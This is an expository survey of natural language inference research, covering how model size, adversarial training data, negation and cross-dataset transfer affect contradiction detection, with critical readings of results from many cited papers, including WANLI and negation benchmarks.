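In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025) prompted a smaller and a larger model from each of three families on four datasets. The larger model scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Microsoft's Phi-3 family. Phi-3-medium beat the smaller Phi-3 on SNLI, 87.4% to 76.3%, but lost to it on SciTail, which is based on science questions, and on SICK, another set of simple sentence pairs, where it scored 74.0% to the smaller model's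 83.4%. A model that was generally better at recognizing contradiction should not fall so far behind on SICK. Phi-3-medium may have seen data like SNLI in training, or it may have applied SNLI's single-scene convention where it didn't belong.

Changing only the prompt can affect accuracy as much as a large change in model size. In the tables of Gupta and colleagues, Mistral-7B has an SNLI accuracy of 45.9% in some comparisons and 67.8% in others, presumably because the prompts differed. That 22-point difference is larger than the one between the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. With eight examples in the prompt, the same Mistral model scored 56.2% on HANS, which is close to guessing. Much smaller fine-tuned models had already almost solved one part of HANS by then.

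### Why a larger model might miss fewer contradictions

One plausible reason is knowledge of words. ESIM, an older network tested on Breaking NLI, did much better on pairs of mutually exclusive words when its training data had contrasted the same pair. Pretraining on a large body of text exposes a model to many more sentences in which Peru and Mexico, or Mars and Venus, are alternatives, and a larger model can retain more from that text. Models of many sizes score high on Breaking NLI, which suggests that even fairly small pretrained models have learned enough about common words. Size may matter more for rare words, but Breaking NLI excludes them by design.

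Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez tried supplying the knowledge directly by looking up in ConceptNet how the words in the two sentences relate. They sorted these relations into four groups, such as opposites or more general terms, and asked the model about each sentence pair four times, each time with a different group. A decision tree, a set of simple rules learned from labelled examples, then combined the four answers. On the diagnostic pairs, this raised the F1 score for non-entailment from 54.3 to 64.1 for a small Llama 3.2 model, but only from 76.3 to 77.8 for Phi-3-medium.

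Adding the ConceptNet relations to the prompt without grouping them slightly lowered the Llama model's score, to 53.6, and putting all the groups into one prompt raised it only to 56.9. Most of the improvement came with the decision tree. The small model apparently had much of the information it needed but was bad at turning it into a label, so knowing the words better is probably not the main reason the larger model needed less help.

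Larger models may also rely less on word overlap. Before any help, the small Llama model's F1 score was 10 points lower for non-entailment than for entailment, as one would expect if it answered "entailment" too readily. For Phi-3-medium, the two scores were within a point. The models come from different companies, so this is only weak evidence that size is responsible. The HANS results for swapped roles also suggest that larger models rely less on overlap, but pretraining seems to have mattered more than the number of parameters.

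### Size and adversarial training

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of model size without adversarial training, and most experiments with adversarial training used one or two small models. Comparing the two kinds of study gives a rough idea of how size and adversarial training trade off. Boufouss and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B on ANLI, and it scored about 4 to 6 points higher on each round of ANLI than the best model in Gupta's study, which was trained without ANLI.

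The best model's scores appear to be those of the 11-billion-parameter T5, judging by the SNLI accuracy reported with them. If so, a Qwen model about 14 times smaller did better after training on adversarial examples. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model scored at chance on both SNLI and ANLI, so its lead can't have come from an existing ability to do the task. However, it is several years newer than T5, and Boufouss and colleagues trained it only once. T5-11B nearly closed the gap after training on WANLI, which contains no examples written to fool a model, so other kinds of examples may also work.

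Kazoom and colleagues provide only weak evidence on whether a larger model gains more from the same adversarial examples. They reported nearly equal gains for four of their five models, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on size, but all four have fewer than a billion parameters, and the paper's baselines are hard to trust.

Larger models could gain either more or less from adversarial training. They may need fewer examples to learn a general rule, such as that different dates for one event conflict, but they may also memorise the particular edits in the training data more easily and learn little else. Chen and colleagues found that synonym training can make a model overlook antonyms, but they measured this only in BERT and RoBERTa, so the risk could also be higher or lower in larger models. An experiment could test the effect of size by training all five sizes of T5 with and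 without the same adversarial examples, then comparing how many contradictions each model finds when the changed word, name or number is of a kind absent from those examples.

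## Negation in models of up to 2026

Adding "not" is the shortest edit that can make a contradiction. Larger models usually do better, but for some years negation seemed to be an exception. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Without instruction tuning, the larger models handled negation no better than the smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Size seems to help in one family of newer models, but even models from 2026 often give the same answer with and without "not".

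### Larger models that ignored "not"

In one test, models had to complete sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of". A completion counted as an error if it was on a list of things that ibuprofen is, such as "painkiller". In the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model made the fewest errors. The error rate, weighted by the model's confidence, was 8% for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 17% for GPT-3 (175 billion) and 20% for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Truong and colleagues link the trend to memorisation. A larger model associates ibuprofen more strongly with painkillers, and "not" may be too weak to overcome that association.

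In a further test, on natural language inference, instruction tuning greatly improved the models' results. Most of the sentence pairs came from a benchmark designed so that negation affects the correct label.

### NLI pairs in which negation matters

Ordinary NLI data is a poor test of negation. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found negation in 22.6% of MultiNLI's sentences but only 1.2% of SNLI's, compared with 27–30% of sentences in conversations. They also examined 100 pairs with negation from each dataset, and in about half of them, removing the negation did not change the correct label. For example, if a man with no shirt is performing with a baton, he is doing things with a baton whether or not he has a shirt.

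They therefore took 500 pairs each from SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE, an older dataset with only two labels, and added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. This gave 4,500 new pairs, which people labelled by hand. One SNLI pair shows why the labels needed checking:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Young man walking dog. | The man is walking his cat. | Contradiction |
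| Young man walking dog. | The man is not walking his cat. | Entailment |
| Young man is not walking dog. | The man is walking his cat. | Neutral |
| Young man is not walking dog. | The man is not walking his cat. | Neutral |

Negating only the hypothesis produced a contradiction in 41% of the SNLI pairs. A detector that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction would therefore misclassify most of these pairs.

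RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary SNLI pairs to 51.9% on the new pairs with negation, below the 56.5% it would have scored by always answering "neutral". On MultiNLI it fell from 87.9% to 66.7%. Hossain and colleagues then added 70% of the new pairs to the training data and tested on the rest. RoBERTa improved from 52.0% to 75.3% on the SNLI pairs but only from 64.0% to 67.3% on the MultiNLI pairs, a gain that could be due to chance with 450 test pairs. About a thousand extra examples may be too few for MultiNLI's longer and more varied sentences.

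The prompted models that Truong's team tested on the same pairs saw no worked examples:

| Source of pairs | Always the most common label | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told that the task involves negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 56.5% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 64.0% | 67.3% |
| MultiNLI | 39.3% | 27.5% | 35.9% | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| RTE | 78.9% | 21.1% | 52.5% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

The low scores of GPT-J and GPT-3 are weak evidence about negation. GPT-J scored 21.1% on RTE, exactly the share of entailments in that set, so it probably answered "entailment" nearly every time. Madaan and colleagues found that later base models also did poorly on ordinary NLI pairs when the prompt contained no examples. The fill-in-the-blank test is better evidence that size didn't help, because base models learn to complete sentences.

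InstructGPT clearly did better, but its training data is not public and may have included similar tasks. On RTE, it barely beat a program that always answers "no entailment", and it did so only when given the hint about negation. Truong's team also found that ChatGPT did well on some of the hardest examples and warned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

InstructGPT also scored higher than GPT-3 (64.7% compared with 46.9%) on a set of 258 pairs from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022). In these pairs the negation covers only part of the sentence, as in "not all people".

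### When "not" reverses an entailment

Negation also reverses the direction of entailment. "The man owns a dog" entails "The man owns a mammal", but "The man does not own a dog" does not entail "The man does not own a mammal", since he might have a cat. On NMoNLI, a set of such negated pairs, a model that ignores "not" gets every label wrong.

Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, found that the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, trained on SNLI, got only 6% of NMoNLI pairs right, when guessing would get half. After training on NMoNLI examples, they scored above 99%. *ScoNe* (2023) reports the same pattern for a BERT trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI. As with the swapped roles in HANS, the models can learn the distinction, but they don't learn it from ordinary NLI data. The 99% may overstate what they learned, because reversing the answer whenever the sentence contains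 "not" would work on every pair.

Tan and Blanco tried a more general remedy. They trained models on 1.7 million Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, then fine-tuned them on SNLI as before. RoBERTa's best score on NMoNLI was 21.5%, which the paper reports as a gain of 258% but is still far worse than guessing. These errors show that a model can treat a negated sentence almost exactly like the sentence without "not", but they aren't missed contradictions, because the correct labels in NMoNLI are entailment and neutral.

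### The same answer with and without "not"

The largest recent test uses questions instead of NLI pairs. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) builds 105,048 pairs of questions from six existing datasets. Each pair has an ordinary question, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and a version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Any answer other than Madrid would be acceptable for "What is not the capital of Spain?", though a sensible answer would name another city.

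They tested eight models on about half of the pairs. The table covers only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation.

| Model | Changed its answer | Changed answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 96.6% |
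| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 97.8% |

The models therefore repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. When they changed it, they nearly always chose an answer of the right type.

In the Gemma family, larger models changed their answers more often, the opposite of the trend in the 2023 fill-in-the-blank test. Each model was tested only on the questions it had answered correctly, and the larger Gemmas had answered more correctly, so the comparison is imperfect. The trend does not hold on one of the six datasets, where the 12-billion-parameter Gemma changed 50.4% of its answers and the 4-billion-parameter one changed 66.4%. Size is not the only influence, since Gemma 3 27B did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5.

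These results come from question answering, not NLI, so they don't translate into a rate of missed contradictions. The model has to produce an answer, whereas an NLI model only compares two given texts. The questions are also strange enough that a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake, since few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain. A fine-tuned NLI model has usually learned to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, which would help it with simple cases such as "approved" and "did not approve", even though the word alone doesn't show that two texts contradict each other.

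The insensitivity to a single word may carry over to NLI, where it would make a detector miss contradictions that depend on "not". The problem also occurs when models can't rely on memorised facts. Two of the datasets ask about invented people, so the model has to use documents supplied with the question, which is closer to NLI. On one of these, SynthWorlds, no model changed more than 43% of its answers.

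### How "not" changes an answer

Yoon and colleagues also studied what happens inside the models, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. A language model forms its answer at the last token of the prompt, over many layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons adjust the result. The researchers ran the same question with and without "not" and copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other. They considered a part important if copying it moved the model towards the other run's answer.

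In cases where the model successfully changed its answer, they found this sequence:

1. In layers 8 to 11, information about "not" reaches the words that give the type of answer, such as "the capital of".
2. Around layers 22 to 25, these and other words pass it on to the last token. The direct route from "not" to the last token has almost no effect.
3. There, "not" shifts the model's internal numbers in a similar direction whatever the question. The researchers call this shift the negation signal.
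4. In later layers, some attention heads give less weight to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
5. Other heads give more weight to "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
6. Certain neurons promote a favourite within the type, such as "Paris".

Subtracting the average negation signal at the last token restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so the signal is a cause of the change. However, it may work differently in other models. Subtracting it at a fixed layer raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence for the later steps is broader, since strengthening the selected heads and neurons made all four models repeat themselves less often.

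### Why confidence makes it harder

A person who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to rule Madrid out. These models do the opposite, and repeat an answer more often when they are confident in it. The mechanism suggests why, because it lowers the score of the original answer without ever excluding it. Suppose "not" always lowers Madrid's score by 2 and raises Paris's by 1:

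| Case | Madrid | Paris | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident, without "not" | 8 | 6 | Madrid |
| Less confident, with "not" | 6 | 7 | Paris |
| More confident, without "not" | 10 | 6 | Madrid |
| More confident, with "not" | 8 | 7 | Madrid |

The neurons tend to promote the same few answers whatever the question, which causes a second kind of failure. If "Paris" is one of those answers and the question is "What is not the capital of France?", the neurons promote the answer that the model should reject. Models changed their answers less often in such cases in 42 of 44 combinations of model and dataset.

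The mechanism is still active when it fails, but weaker. One attention head in Gemma 3 12B reduced its weight on words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when the model repeated its answer. In the failed cases, doubling the neurons' response to "not" and removing the heads' contribution from words like "Spain" reduced the share of repeated answers from 100% to 57.6%.

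The role of confidence is less certain. If confident answers survive correction because the model retrieves them more strongly, the attention heads that retrieve the answer should support it more when the correction fails. There was no such increase in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was lower when the correction failed. Confidence and repetition are linked on average, but the correction may fail mostly because it is weak, not because the original answer is unusually strong.

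### Stronger corrections for confident answers

The training method that Yoon and colleagues propose, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), exaggerates the change that "not" already makes. If z(x) is the list of scores for the ordinary question and z(x_not) the list for the negated one, the target scores are:

target = z(x) + β · [z(x_not) − z(x)]

With β = 1, the target is the model's current output. The method chooses the smallest β between 1 and 20 that makes another answer lead the original by as much as the original led on the ordinary question. In the table's less confident case, Madrid led by 2, so β is 1.33 and the scores are about 5.3 for Madrid and 7.3 for Paris. In the more confident case, Madrid led by 4, so β is 2.67 and the scores are about 4.7 and 8.7. A more confident answer therefore gets a larger correction. Training moves the model towards these targets on negated questions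 and penalises any change on ordinary ones.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B this way on one of the six datasets and compared it with three standard methods. Fine-tuning trains the model to give a specified alternative, unlikelihood training only makes the original answer less probable, and DPO trains the model to prefer an alternative to the original. The last three columns cover the five datasets not used in training. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most frequent one.

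| Training | Changed answers, training dataset | Changed answers, other datasets | Right type | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

ALiT is the only method that does well in every column. With unlikelihood training and DPO, over 40% of the changed answers on other datasets were of the wrong type, and fine-tuning made the model rely on a few stock answers. ALiT lowered the average score on four general benchmarks only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

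ALiT's reported rates of changed answers are inconsistent. The rate was 40.2% on questions where the original answer was the model's top choice and 67.1% on the rest, which can't average to 85%. The main table may still be right, but the size of the gain on the hardest questions is unclear.

ALiT would need modification before use on a contradiction detector, because it is based on the assumption that the answer should always change when "not" appears. In NLI, the correct label often stays the same. A detector trained to change its label every time would find more contradictions but also raise more false alarms, which is the reverse of the problem with synonym training.

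### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

The wording of a negation can matter as much as its presence. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models short premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The task is close to NLI, but the answers are yes or no. In one example, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the conclusion is that he will probably be there. They worded the negated question in two ways, "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?", and counted "no" as the right answer to both.

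On average, the models scored 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

Most of the gap for these two models probably comes from the wording of the question. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that in everyday English, someone who thinks he'll be there tends to answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" If "yes" had counted as correct, Sonnet 4.6 would have scored about 82%, slightly better than with the prefix. It seems to have drawn the right inference and read the question as most people would. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, which may have made the models more sensitive to wording. "Does the source contradict this claim?" is a safer prompt for detecting contradictions than "Is it not correct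 that the source supports this claim?"

However, Tan and Blanco found that prefixes were harder than single-word negations when the negation was in a passage that the model had to understand. RoBERTa answered 57.2% of questions correctly when the passage used a single word such as "not", but 51.3% when it used a prefix or suffix, as in "careless". Training on sentences that precede such words raised its overall accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%, compared with 65.2% for training on single-word negations. But further training on text without negation raised it to 63.9%, so most of RoBERTa's gain may have little to do with negation. The same control lowered accuracy in three other models.

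### Negation in search

Many fact-checking systems search for evidence before an NLI model judges it. The search often compares embeddings of whole passages. The embeddings capture the topic well, but a statement and its negation have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings tend to be close. The word representations that contributed to the failures on Breaking NLI had a similar weakness.

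Tan and Blanco tested models on NevIR, a search benchmark about negation. Each item has two queries and two documents, and the model has to match each query with the right document. After fine-tuning on this task, BERT was right 69.7% of the time and RoBERTa 73.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Extra training on negation raised RoBERTa to 77.4%.

Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, found a much larger failure when they searched for evidence against biomedical claims. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. Their elaborate embedding-based methods scored 0.023, as if the first correct result were always about 43rd, while a keyword search system scored 0.750.

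They blame embeddings that could not distinguish negated statements. That can only be part of the explanation, because if a claim and its negation had identical embeddings, a search for one would also find the other. The more likely problem is that the search doesn't separate passages that disagree with the claim from the many others on the topic, so supporting passages can fill the top places. An NLI model given only those passages will correctly label the claim as entailed by them, but the system as a whole will have missed the contradiction.

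Sahoo and colleagues use keyword search to find 1,000 documents, keep only sentences that match one of 23 negation patterns, such as "no evidence of", and pass those to an NLI model. Their system came second for contradictions in a 2025 competition on biomedical question answering. The filter suits medical papers, which often report that a study found no effect, but it discards every contradiction without a negation word, such as a sentence that gives a different dose or date from the claim.

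## From one NLI dataset to another

People who want to check their own texts for contradictions rarely have thousands of labelled examples. They usually take a model trained on a public NLI dataset and hope it works on their texts. Researchers can easily test whether a model works on data from a different source by training it on one public dataset and testing it on another.

### SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

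Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI or on both, then tested them on data from other sources. One of these was SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs that its makers generated automatically from descriptions of photos and videos. The table shows BERT and the older network ESIM:

| Training data | Test data | ESIM | BERT |
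|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2% | 75.5% |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8% | 84.0% |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4% | 80.4% |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9% | 55.0% |
| Both | SNLI | 87.5% | 90.6% |
| Both | SICK | 54.5% | 59.1% |

The six models' accuracy fell by an average of 24.9 points when the test data came from a new source. KIM, which did so well on Breaking NLI thanks to WordNet, lost as much as the others, so extra information about antonyms and categories was evidently not enough to prevent the drop.

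BERT trained on SNLI scored 14.9 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI, while BERT trained on MultiNLI lost only 3.6 points when tested on SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that training on several genres helps. However, these drops also reflect the difficulty of the tests, since MultiNLI is harder. Comparing each model with a BERT trained on the target dataset is more informative. The SNLI-trained BERT scores 8.5 points below that baseline on MultiNLI, and the MultiNLI-trained BERT scores 10 points below it on SNLI, so by this measure MultiNLI's variety gave BERT no advantage.

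The results on SICK are more surprising, because its sentences resemble SNLI's photo captions. BERT still did far worse on SICK than on MultiNLI, which covers unfamiliar genres but whose writers and labellers followed almost the same instructions as SNLI's. The way people build and label a dataset therefore seems to affect transfer more than its subject does.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't count errors by label, but they give 19 sample errors on SICK. The most common kind, with six cases, was labelling a neutral pair as a contradiction. In one such pair, the first sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves, and the second describes a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. The sentences conflict under SNLI's convention, which treats the two as the same child, but SICK labels the pair neutral because there could be two children.

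Five of the 19 were missed contradictions, some of them subtle. In one pair, a child going down a slide is blond in the first sentence and dark-haired in the second, and the MultiNLI-trained BERT labelled the pair as entailment. That is a real failure, but SICK's own labels are hard to predict. Another pair, with a cowboy cornering a barrel in one sentence and a cowgirl in the other, is labelled neutral, and it isn't obvious why a difference in hair colour makes a contradiction when a difference in sex doesn't.

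### Why datasets for the same task differ

Differences in labelling rules between datasets are the hardest problem to fix with a better model, because the two sentences don't show which rule applies. A model that has perfectly learned SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same scene will still lose points on FEVER, which doesn't follow that convention.

Genre and length also affect transfer. As Boufouss and colleagues point out, ANLI's premises are several sentences long, and the label may depend on a single date or comparison. Training only on SNLI's captions gives a model no practice in finding that detail. Their graph-based model takes lists of simple facts as input instead of sentences. After training on SNLI, it scored 89.2% on that dataset but 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on the three rounds of ANLI, which is no better than guessing.

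Shortcuts also differ between datasets. SNLI's link between "cat" and contradiction, for example, would be useless in a set of news reports. In a 2021 experiment that Lappin describes, BERT fine-tuned on corrupted, meaningless sentences still scored implausibly well on ordinary pairs. It must have relied largely on surface cues, which can disappear when the source of the data changes.

### Larger models closed one gap but not another

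Gupta and colleagues looked for combinations of training and test data that models now handle well. A combination qualified if at least one of their 19 fine-tuned models scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points on the out-of-domain test. Fourteen combinations across several tasks qualified, many of them involving sentiment, such as training on film reviews and testing on product reviews. Almost none of the fact-checking combinations qualified.

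Training on MultiNLI and testing on SNLI was among the 14. The 11-billion-parameter T5 trained this way scored 91.5% on MultiNLI and 90.2% on SNLI, only 2 points below the same model trained on SNLI. For BERT, the gap had been 10 points. In the other direction, a smaller T5 trained on SNLI lost 3.3 points on MultiNLI, just over the limit. Poor transfer between these two datasets has largely disappeared, though in 2026 Lappin still cites BERT's results as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

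The drop in accuracy remains for Dialogue NLI (DNLI), a dataset of sentences from conversations. The smallest GPT-2 lost the least between MultiNLI and DNLI, falling 14.8 points from 81.7% to 66.9%. Every other model lost at least as much, so even the largest T5 can have scored no more than about 77% on DNLI. MultiNLI includes telephone conversations, so unfamiliarity with spoken language probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Different labelling rules may be partly responsible, but the study doesn't examine the errors.

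Gupta and colleagues recommend DNLI for future tests. They note that GLUE-X, a benchmark for measuring out-of-domain accuracy, omits DNLI but includes the combinations that models already handle.

### Seven outside tests for the same model

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked whether a model that does well on one outside test also does well on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models, ranging from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on 128 examples each from SNLI or MultiNLI. They then tested each model on seven other datasets.

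Some of these datasets have only two labels, so the researchers reduced the others to two. According to the paper's appendix, they removed every neutral pair and asked the model a yes-or-no question about each remaining pair. "Yes" meant entailment and "No" meant anything else, so random guessing would score 50%.

Removing the neutral pairs makes SNLI and MultiNLI much easier, because the model only has to separate entailments from contradictions. It also means that "No" always marks a contradiction in training, whereas in HANS it also covers hypotheses that the premise neither entails nor contradicts. A model could therefore have learned to recognise contradictions and still have no basis for answering "No" to these hypotheses.

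The table shows results for the largest model in each family, averaged over three runs. SciTail uses science questions, RTE is a general entailment set, and WNLI tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. In PAWS, the model must decide whether pairs of sentences with scrambled word order are paraphrases.

| Test set | OPT 30B, trained on SNLI | OPT 30B, trained on MultiNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on SNLI | OLMo2 32B, trained on MultiNLI |
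|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1% | 86.8% | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 86.0% | 89.0% | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 74.7% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 71.2% | 70.9% | 69.2% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 61.5% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 50.7% | 73.9% | 68.2% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 48.6% | 69.6% | 66.9% |

OPT 30B trained on SNLI scored 86.0% on MultiNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, which is about chance level. OPT beat OLMo2 by a wide margin on SciTail but lost to it on ANLI, so a developer who tested them on only one of these two datasets would choose a different model depending on the dataset. The choice between SNLI and MultiNLI as training data made less difference, and never changed a score on the last six test sets by more than 7 points.

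Larger models did not reliably do better either. OLMo2 13B did worse than OLMo2 7B in 13 of 14 comparisons on other datasets. It had barely learned the task, scoring only 61.2% on MultiNLI after training on it, compared with 75.1% for the 7B model. More examples helped only some models. Going from 32 to 128 MultiNLI examples raised OLMo2 32B's score on ANLI from 57.5% to 68.3%, but OPT 30B stayed between 52% and 53%.

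All these figures are uncertain, because models trained on so few examples vary a lot between runs. OLMo2 32B's SNLI score of 81.8%, for example, has a spread of 24.8 points. The results are better evidence about adapting a model with a handful of examples than about detectors trained on hundreds of thousands.

### Does one outside test predict another?

Accuracy on most test sets rises together during training, simply because the model is learning the task. To see whether two outside tests have anything more in common, Boglioni and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part that in-domain accuracy explains. They tested each model at several checkpoints during fine-tuning and fitted a curve, f, that predicts accuracy on an outside test from in-domain accuracy. The residual e at checkpoint t is how far the model did better or worse than predicted:

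e(t) = outside accuracy(t) − f(in-domain accuracy(t))

The partial correlation between outside tests A and B is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ(A, B) = corr(e_A, e_B)

Suppose a model has these accuracies at four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | In-domain | HANS, predicted | HANS, actual | ANLI, predicted | ANLI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 52% | 50% | 49% |
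| 2 | 70% | 54% | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| 3 | 80% | 58% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| 4 | 90% | 62% | 64% | 59% | 58% |

HANS and ANLI accuracy have an ordinary correlation of 0.76, but their partial correlation is −1. The residuals are +2, −2, −2, +2 for HANS and −1, +1, +1, −1 for ANLI, so whenever the model does better than expected on one test, it does worse than expected on the other.

In the real experiments, the researchers found no general pattern in the partial correlations between test sets. The same two sets could have a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and they didn't depend much on whether the training data came from SNLI or MultiNLI. Doing unusually well on one outside test set therefore didn't predict doing unusually well on another.

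This result compares checkpoints of one model, so a single test might still help someone choose between different models. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly identical, so a slow drift during training could produce a strong correlation in either direction by chance. OPT's accuracy on the outside tests fluctuated a lot during training, but OLMo2's was fairly steady, so its correlations may be mostly noise. The uneven scores of the finished models are a simpler reason to test a detector on several datasets.

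### WANLI: machine-written pairs that people label

If SNLI and MultiNLI are unreliable training data, a different dataset might do better. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built one from the most useful parts of MultiNLI in four stages:

1. **Choosing examples.** They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most during training. For each of these, they found four similar pairs with the same label.
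2. **Writing.** GPT-3 read the five pairs and wrote new ones that followed the same pattern.
3. **Filtering.** A program kept the half of the new pairs about which RoBERTa had been most undecided.
4. **Labelling.** Two crowd workers labelled each pair, and could also revise it or throw it out.

For the third stage, the researchers ran each new pair through the versions of RoBERTa saved after each pass through the training data. Its score is the largest standard deviation of any label's probability:

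σ = max over labels y of SD(p₁(y), p₂(y), …)

If three versions give "contradiction" probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, the standard deviation for that label is about 0.24. If all three give 0.9, it is zero. A high score means that RoBERTa's predictions changed during training, which often happens on pairs where the usual shortcuts fail.

WANLI has 107,885 pairs, and people revised only 3.5% of them. In one contradiction, the premise gives directions south from a park's southern entrance, while the hypothesis gives directions north from its northern entrance. Only 15% of the pairs are contradictions. GPT-3 had difficulty imitating them, probably because its training text was mostly coherent.

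WANLI has weaker shortcuts than MultiNLI. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on a balanced version of WANLI, compared with 49.6% for MultiNLI at the same size. In MultiNLI, contradictions also tend to be the pairs least similar in meaning, so a model that learns this pattern may miss subtle contradictions. In WANLI, contradictory and neutral hypotheses are about equally similar to their premises. But WANLI also has new cues, such as the words "second" and "was", which may reflect how GPT-3 writes.

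### What WANLI and mixed datasets improve

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WANLI, on MultiNLI and on various mixtures:

| Training data | Training pairs | Diagnostic pairs | HANS | ANLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 68.5% | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.3% |
| MultiNLI and FEVER | 601,000 | 67.6% | 76.1% | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| MultiNLI and ANLI | 556,000 | 66.8% | 77.9% | 53.8% | 72.3% |
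| MultiNLI, SNLI and ANLI | 943,000 | 68.8% | 78.7% | 54.2% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 71.6% | 82.0% | 36.8% | 70.8% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7% | 89.3% | 41.1% | 70.1% |

Training on WANLI gave higher scores than training on MultiNLI on all eight outside tests in the study, with about a quarter as many pairs. Adding another dataset to MultiNLI mainly helped on that dataset's own test. Adding FEVER raised the score on FEVER by 8.6 points and adding ANLI raised the score on ANLI by 21 points, but neither improved the scores on HANS or the diagnostic pairs.

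Adding MultiNLI to the WANLI training data lowered accuracy by 7 points on HANS and 4 on ANLI. Liu and colleagues suggest that more data doesn't help when most of it is easy. Accuracy could also have dropped because MultiNLI is four times the size of WANLI and so made up most of the training data.

The WANLI paper says that WANLI also beats the mixtures on every outside test. FEVER looks like an exception, since the mixture of MultiNLI and ANLI scored 72.3% there and WANLI scored 70.1%. The paper may not count FEVER as an outside test, because much of ANLI comes from Wikipedia, as FEVER does. But that similarity is a good reason to include ANLI when building a fact-checker.

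The gains are also limited evidence of better contradiction detection, because five of the eight tests, including HANS, don't separate neutral pairs from contradictions. Nearly half of WANLI's training pairs are neutral, so a model trained on it may do better on these tests simply by answering "neutral" more often. On FEVER, which keeps all three labels, training on WANLI beat training on MultiNLI by less than 2 points.

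The 9-point gain on ANLI has a different weakness as evidence. In two of the three rounds, annotators wrote examples to fool RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI and other older data, so any new training data has an advantage.

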